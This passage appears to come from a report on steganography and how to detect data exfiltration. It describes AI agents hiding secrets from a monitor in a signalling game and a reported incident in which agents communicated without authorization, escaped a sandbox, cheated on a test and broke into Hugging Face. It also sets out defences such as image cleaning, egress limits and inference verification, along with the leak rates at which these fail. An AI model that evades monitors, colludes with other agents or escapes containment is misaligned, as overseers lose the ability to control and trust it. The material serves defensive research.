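Each sending model played ten games of 60 rounds. Sol was always both the receiver and the monitor. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

| Sending model | Summaries that passed the monitor at the end | Receiver's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.4% | 21.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.0% | 36.9% |
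| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 3.8% |

With Sol as the sender, the receiver got the secret almost every time, and the monitor approved every final summary. The receiver had learned from earlier rounds to associate small differences in wording with particular connections. A receiver without that history did no better than guessing on the same summaries, and the monitor didn't have the history either. Rewording the summaries disrupted a channel the agents had already established. But when another program reworded every message from the first round on, all three pairs tested still learned to communicate.

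The low scores are harder to interpret, because the test measures only whether the secret arrives and can't fully distinguish unwillingness to leak it from inability. Luna's summaries mostly passed the monitor, but the receiver learned nothing from them. Luna may have obeyed the instruction or lacked the skill. Dineen and colleagues lean towards a lack of skill, and suggest that some models have crossed a threshold. Sonnet scored below chance because the monitor blocked nearly all its final summaries, and a blocked message counted as a failure. Opus established a channel in three games out of ten.

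Each summary also carried very little information. A choice among four connections is two bits, and at 98.8% accuracy a summary carries about 1.9 bits. Sending the compressed 300-word text from the Pulsar tests would take about 5,600 summaries. But two bits can matter a great deal if they are the secret, as they were here.

The experiment shows that some models will pass on confidential information against instructions when doing so raises their score. It doesn't show that they do this without such a reward, or that they would use pictures.

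In a real case from 2026, AI agents communicated without being asked to on a much larger scale. During training in May, agents at OpenAI began leaving each other notes in an internal store of software packages, starting with a request for a missing file. In July, agents in a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, found that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate environment, had used a message board of this kind to help each other cheat on the test, and that 700 of them joined the attack (summarized in Greenblatt, 2026).

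Dellinger connects this incident with Fable's drawings and, citing Forlini's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (*Fortune*, 2026), reports that OpenAI's agents encoded information in images to get around restrictions. Forlini's article describes notes in files and folder names and doesn't mention images. OpenAI's technical report on the incident does describe agents encoding data in an image during the July intrusion, but they did it to retrieve the data, not to hide a message for another agent.

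Nobody told the agents to write to each other, so their messages are still evidence that they were inclined to communicate. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official messaging tool, and believes that they generalized from this to improvised channels and that training then reinforced the habit. In one training run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that other agents were not supposed to have, rose sharply. Task difficulty also seems to have played a part. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

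These agents ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, on a test that pushed them to keep trying, so the numbers don't apply to ordinary use. The agents also didn't hide their notes in the sense of the prisoners' problem. The early notes were plain text that anyone who opened the files could read. OpenAI's security staff came across the message board on June 27, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

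An agent gains nothing by disguising its notes as long as plain ones get through. After OpenAI restricted the package store in early July, agents found another way within days, leaving notes in folder names. This is still far from hiding messages in pictures, but it fits the analysis by Motwani and colleagues, in which agents have a reason to hide their messages only once open ones have a downside.

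## What can content monitoring and exfiltration detection still do?

If stego files have exactly the same distribution as covers, an observer without the key can't tell from the files whether anyone is sending messages, even with a better detector or more of the sender's pictures. But without knowing which pictures carry a message, a defender can still alter files, limit how much data leaves, check how its own generator produced the files, or investigate the people and computers involved.

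### Cleaning every picture

Sanitisation alters every passing file, so it doesn't depend on a detector. In *Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways*, Frants and Agaian (2025) tested a version for gateways, the machines that carry an organisation's traffic. Their program adds a little noise to each picture, shifts the noisy picture slightly in the direction that most disrupts a diffusion model's reconstruction, and then uses that model to remove the noise. The picture looks the same to a person, but a receiver who has to retrace how a model made it to read a hidden message should get the wrong result.

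The test used 64 pictures made with Pulsar, each 256 by 256 pixels. One version of the program shifts the three color channels of each pixel together, and the other shifts them separately. The similarity score in the table is SSIM, a standard measure that equals 1 for identical pictures.

| Treatment | Messages lost | Wrong bits | Similarity to original | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 28.8% | 1.000 | under 1 ms |
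| Noise added and removed, no shift | 7.8% | 47.0% | 0.998 | 28 ms |
| JPEG at quality 90 | 89.1% | 48.5% | 0.989 | 2 ms |
| JPEG at quality 70 | 100% | 49.3% | 0.968 | 2 ms |
| Cleaning, colors together | 98.4% | 48.6% | 0.994 | 83 ms |
| Cleaning, colors separately | 100% | 49.5% | 0.988 | 83 ms |

The pictures were only slightly damaged. Their signal-to-noise ratios of 46.3 and 43.8 decibels mean that brightness was typically off by 1.2 to 1.6 steps on a 256-step scale.

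The "messages lost" column is less informative than it looks. Frants and Agaian counted a message as recovered if at most 48% of its bits were wrong, but random guessing would get 50% wrong. Even in untouched pictures, 29% of the bits were wrong. The stated payload was 8,192 bytes per picture, about 13 times what Jois and colleagues measured for Pulsar's pictures of places of worship, so the channel may have been overloaded from the start.

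The generous threshold also makes the simpler treatments look worse than they were. Adding and removing noise without the shift left 92% of the messages intact by that threshold, even though 47% of the bits were wrong. If the errors were independent, even an ideal error-correcting code could have recovered only about 22 of the 8,192 bytes.

Pulsar's messages are fragile, as the upload tests by Jois and colleagues had already shown, so a gateway may not need the new cleaning program to destroy them. JPEG compression at quality 90 scrambled the bits about as thoroughly in about a forty-fifth of the time, with slightly more visible damage. Treating every picture that OpenAI's users generate would take about 550 graphics processors with the cleaning program, but only a dozen processors with compression. The cleaning program also used the same diffusion model that had made the pictures, an advantage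 that a gateway would rarely have. Frants and Agaian tested only Pulsar, not any hiding scheme designed to survive compression.

### What cleaning misses and what it damages

A gateway has to leave pictures usable, and nobody can say exactly which details a picture needs. Network traffic is easier because protocol rules define what each part of a data packet means. The 2002 paper *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* deliberately focused on network protocols. It introduced "minimal requisite fidelity", which Los Alamos National Laboratory describes as a level of quality that users accept but that destroys hidden data. For a picture, that level depends on the viewer, since a radiologist needs details that a reader of the staff newsletter doesn't.

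Cleaning an image does not remove a message that is part of the scene if the scene stays recognisable. Claude Fable 5.1 hid sentences in skylines and stars, whose heights and positions would be the same after cleaning. Small payloads spread over a whole picture are also hard to remove, and some of Bauer and colleagues' messages survived even strong JPEG compression.

Cleaning should shrink a hidden channel but not close it, because some hidden messages can survive alteration. Hopper and colleagues proved that a hidden message can be both secret and robust against an observer who can make only limited changes. Wang and Moulin likewise require an altered file to stay close to the one that was sent. *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models* (2025) calls a message hidden in text weakly robust if it survives small local changes, and strongly robust if it survives paraphrasing that keeps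 the meaning.

A fixed cleaning rule may also stop working over time. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) points out that people who work out how an observer alters traffic can adapt to it, and studies observers that change their rules. The paper covers network traffic, but an image gateway could also vary how it alters images, as long as it keeps testing each variant for damage to ordinary files.

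Cleaning can destroy legitimate marks along with hidden messages. Moderate JPEG compression leaves most watermarks intact, as described earlier, but diffusion models are more likely to destroy them. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) examines how ordinary editing with diffusion tools unintentionally removes invisible watermarks. *Vanishing Watermarks* (2026) warns that provenance systems must account for such "laundering". Frants and Agaian cite earlier work on removing watermarks with generative AI as a reason to expect their own approach to work. Their program changes a picture much less than a full edit does, so some marks may survive it, but they report no tests of this.

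A gateway could read and record any watermark before cleaning the picture. The record helps the organisation, but not the next person who receives the picture. Signed photographs have a similar problem, since changing the pixels invalidates the signature. A newspaper that cleaned every incoming photograph would destroy the evidence that it came straight from a camera.

### Limits on volume

Even a perfectly secure method can hide only a limited amount of data in each picture. Pulsar's highest-capacity model hides about 600 bytes per picture. At that rate, a thief would need 1.7 billion pictures to move one terabyte, which is about as many as OpenAI's users generate in three days. A 32-byte encryption key, however, fits easily in a single picture.

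Suppose an organisation lets at most 1,000 pictures a day leave its network, and each carries 600 stolen bytes.

| What the thief wants | Size | Pictures needed | Time under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 32 bytes | 1 | Same day |
| A customer list | 1 megabyte | 1,700 | Under two days |
| A database | 1 gigabyte | 1.7 million | 4.6 years |
| A large AI model | 1 terabyte | 1.7 billion | 4,600 years |

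Limits on outgoing data can stop bulk theft, but they do little to protect small secrets. An organisation can't set a limit low enough to stop a key from leaking without banning pictures altogether. It is better off restricting who can read the key and replacing it often, so that a stolen copy soon becomes useless.

AI companies have a particular interest in such limits because their most valuable possession, a model's *weights*, is very large. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They can fill a terabyte, and whoever has them can run the model without the company's safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights and can block unusually heavy traffic. The company hopes eventually to set the limits so low that even an intruder already inside its systems would struggle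 to get the weights out unnoticed. It adds that this work forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems.

A company that sells pictures and video has to set a looser limit on outgoing data than one that sells only text. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate how much data a typical customer receives in a day. Ten pages of text come to 240,000 bits. Adding one picture brings the total to about 12 million, and adding half an hour each of speech and video brings it to 9.2 billion, more than 38,000 times the text alone. Most of those bits could never carry a provably secure hidden message, but the company can't assume those bits are harmless, because a thief who controls the server may settle for a cruder way of hiding data.

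Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model's servers physically separate from the machines that send finished media to customers. The servers holding the weights then need to send only text, and the company can limit them accordingly.

Compression can tighten the limit further. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, had a model rewrite its answers concisely and then compressed them to about 3% of their original size. At that rate, Brown's ten pages would take about 7,200 bits instead of 240,000. In a more extreme version, a small model on the customer's side drafts an answer and the large model sends back only ten yes-or-no corrections. This let the small model solve 23% to 72% of the problems that only the large model had solved on easier tests, and 7% to 38% on harder ones. At ten bits per answer, stealing a terabyte would take 800 billion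 answers, but stealing a 32-byte key would take 26.

### Rerunning the generator

The proofs of perfect security assume that the observer doesn't know the random choices behind a file. A company that runs the generator can know them, because it can fix the seed for each answer in advance and keep a copy. A second, trusted server can then repeat the calculation with the same seed. If the first server has replaced some of the random choices with stolen data, the two outputs differ.

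In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed this check for language models. On a 30-billion-parameter model, it limited undetected leaks from a compromised server to less than 0.5% of the server's traffic, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. If a model takes up one terabyte and the company sends out one terabyte a day, the shortest time for an undetected theft rises from about one day to more than 200. The one-day figure is pessimistic, because a thief who used the whole day's traffic would leave every customer without an answer.

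Slowing a theft has some value even if the theft eventually succeeds. An attacker who copies data from many servers at once may finish before anyone can react. A leak that takes weeks gives security staff time to find it, and if it takes years, the stolen model may no longer be worth having.

Two honest servers can produce different text because a rounding difference can change which of two almost tied words is chosen. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) reports that, in tests of four models, between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, so an alarm at every mismatch would be useless.

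Their monitor combines evidence from many answers, as pooled steganalysis does with pictures. It looks for mismatches that are hard to explain by rounding, and keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each answer it multiplies the score by

1 + λ × (A − *q*)

*A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The highest plausible rate of such answers in honest traffic is *q*, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. With *q* = 0.1 and λ = 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and any other answer halves it. In honest traffic the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. If half the answers are suspicious, the score passes 200 after about 11 answers.

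The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. Ville's theorem limits the probability that an honest server ever reaches this score to 1 in 200, however long the monitoring continues. Allowing for errors in estimating *q*, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues put the total risk of ever raising a false alarm at 1%. This is a much stronger guarantee than a 1% error rate per file, which keeps producing false alarms as more files are checked. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and server software stay as they were when the company measured *q*.

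The monitor detected every simulated attacker who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms in the tests. Attackers who knew the seed and leaked slowly were harder to detect. On one model, the monitor never detected a leak of 0.03 bits per token (a word or piece of a word) within 250 answers. At that rate, an attacker could leak a 32-byte key in about 30 answers of the length used in the tests.

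All these experiments used text. A company could rerun an image generator in the same way, but it would first have to measure how much pictures with no hidden message differ from one machine to another. The check can't help with a picture that an employee makes at home. It also can't catch a model that has learned to hide messages in its choice of words, because rerunning it would produce the same coded words.

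### Evidence outside the file

A secret has to exist in readable form before anyone can hide it, usually on a computer that belongs to the organisation. General Electric caught Xiaoqing Zheng, the engineer who hid turbine files in a picture, at that stage. Behr (2018), in *Were GE trade secrets hidden in photo headed for China?*, gives details from the criminal complaint. In 2014 Zheng copied 19,020 files to an external drive, and told the company he had deleted them. GE later began monitoring his computer because of 400 encrypted files. In July 2018 the monitoring recorded him encrypting and hiding 40 files, and captured his password. He was later sentenced to 24 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former GE Power Engineer Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Economic Espionage*.

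A perfectly secure hiding scheme would not have helped Zheng, since GE never had to find anything in the picture. But this kind of evidence can be slow. Four years passed between the mass copying and his arrest, and the FBI said he admitted to using the method about five to ten times.

Records of who opened which files take few resources to keep and are useful however the data leaves. They work best when someone opens far more files than the job requires. If an engineer takes only the files he works on every day, his access records look much like those of a diligent colleague.

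Software controls can keep open image models and programs that hide messages in media off an organisation's computers. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on its staff's computers, and requires two people to authorise access to model weights. Restricting software is inconvenient, especially for researchers who try new software every week, and works only on the company's own machines.

An organisation can also keep records of what its generators make, including the prompt, seed and model version. Identifiers like the one in Microsoft Paint can link a picture to such a record. A picture presented as the organisation's own output but matching no record would deserve a closer look. But records can have gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled safety filters on the platforms where outside contractors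 rated Anthropic's models. The setting also switched off logging for eleven months.

The behavior of accounts and the contacts between them can reveal a sender even when the files show no sign of a hidden message. Anthropic (2026), for example, labels groups it has seen abusing its models and tracks them across cases. Sudden changes in posting habits, or several accounts that always act together, can justify a closer look, but they can't show that a message exists. Many innocent people also change their habits or post in groups. Contact records are least useful when the sender posts in public.

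### A company, a platform and a laboratory

A company can usually alter everything that crosses its own network. It can clean outgoing pictures by recompressing them, limit attachments, block personal email and inspect the computers it owns. Controlling access to the most valuable data should come first, because neither cleaning nor a volume limit will reliably protect a password. Medical scans and design files need exact pixels, so the company has to exempt them from cleaning and watch who sends them. None of these measures stops an employee from photographing the screen with a phone.

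A public platform has much less freedom to alter files because they belong to its users. Photographers and artists want their work left intact, and California will soon limit how far large platforms can strip provenance data. Many platforms compress pictures anyway to save space, which also disrupts fragile schemes. A platform can limit how often an account posts and compare millions of accounts. But it can't look at the sender's computer or know which data is missing from another company.

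A laboratory that runs AI agents has the most control. It can log every tool the agents use, which would invalidate the assumption behind the hidden channels that Rippin and colleagues' agents built. It can run the image generator itself with recorded seeds instead of letting agents operate one. If a task needs only a number or a short answer, it can stop agents from sending each other pictures. These measures slow the work and prevent agents from doing some tasks.

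This control depends on how complete the laboratory's list of channels is and how readily the laboratory acts on what it finds. At OpenAI, staff who found the agents' message board let the test continue, and the agents soon replaced a restricted channel with a different one. Rerunning the model wouldn't have flagged the agents' notes either, because the notes were part of the model's normal output.

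### The dispute over mass scanning

Governments could require platforms to search everyone's pictures for hidden messages. The European Union has spent years debating a related proposal, which opponents call Chat Control. It concerns images of child sexual abuse, not steganography, but it raises the same question of whether companies should scan the private messages of people who are not suspected of any crime.

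Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against a temporary scanning law, reports that the Parliament let it pass in July 2026 although 314 members voted against it and 276 in favor (*EU Parliament greenlights Chat Control 1.0*, 2026). Stan (*EU Parliament revives child-abuse scanning bill*, 2026) describes a rarely used procedure and an exception for encrypted messages that "satisfied neither side". Breyer also reports that talks on a permanent law in late September ended without a deal on mass scanning (*Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*, 2026).

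The case for scanning is weaker for hidden messages than for abuse images. A platform can compare a picture with a list of known abuse images, and investigators can check a match by looking at the picture. No such list exists for hidden messages. In the earlier example of 100 million pictures, nearly every flag was a false alarm, and investigators could rarely confirm this without searching somebody's computer. A sender with a perfectly secure scheme would be flagged no more often than anyone else. Scanning end-to-end encrypted chats would also mean inspecting pictures on people's phones.

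Supporters of scanning can fairly answer that many senders are careless. A simple check of file structure, for instance, exposes much malware and is worth having. It reveals almost nothing about what people say to each other and doesn't require the power to search their messages for statistical anomalies.

Cleaning everyone's pictures avoids accusing anyone, but it still limits people's freedom. The same hidden channels can carry stolen files out of a company and news into a censored country, and a platform can't block one use without blocking the other. *STEAD* (2026), which proposes a robust scheme for text, assumes that a censor will hold back because excessive interference "may provoke strong public opposition". That restraint is weakest under governments with little to fear from public opinion, where people are most likely to need such channels.

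The security gain from mass scanning seems too small to justify the harm to innocent people. Targeted searches have a much better record. GE, for example, had specific reasons to watch one engineer before he emailed the picture. Police lose little if the law requires them to have such reasons before they search, because mass scanning would give them a list of suspects who are nearly all innocent.
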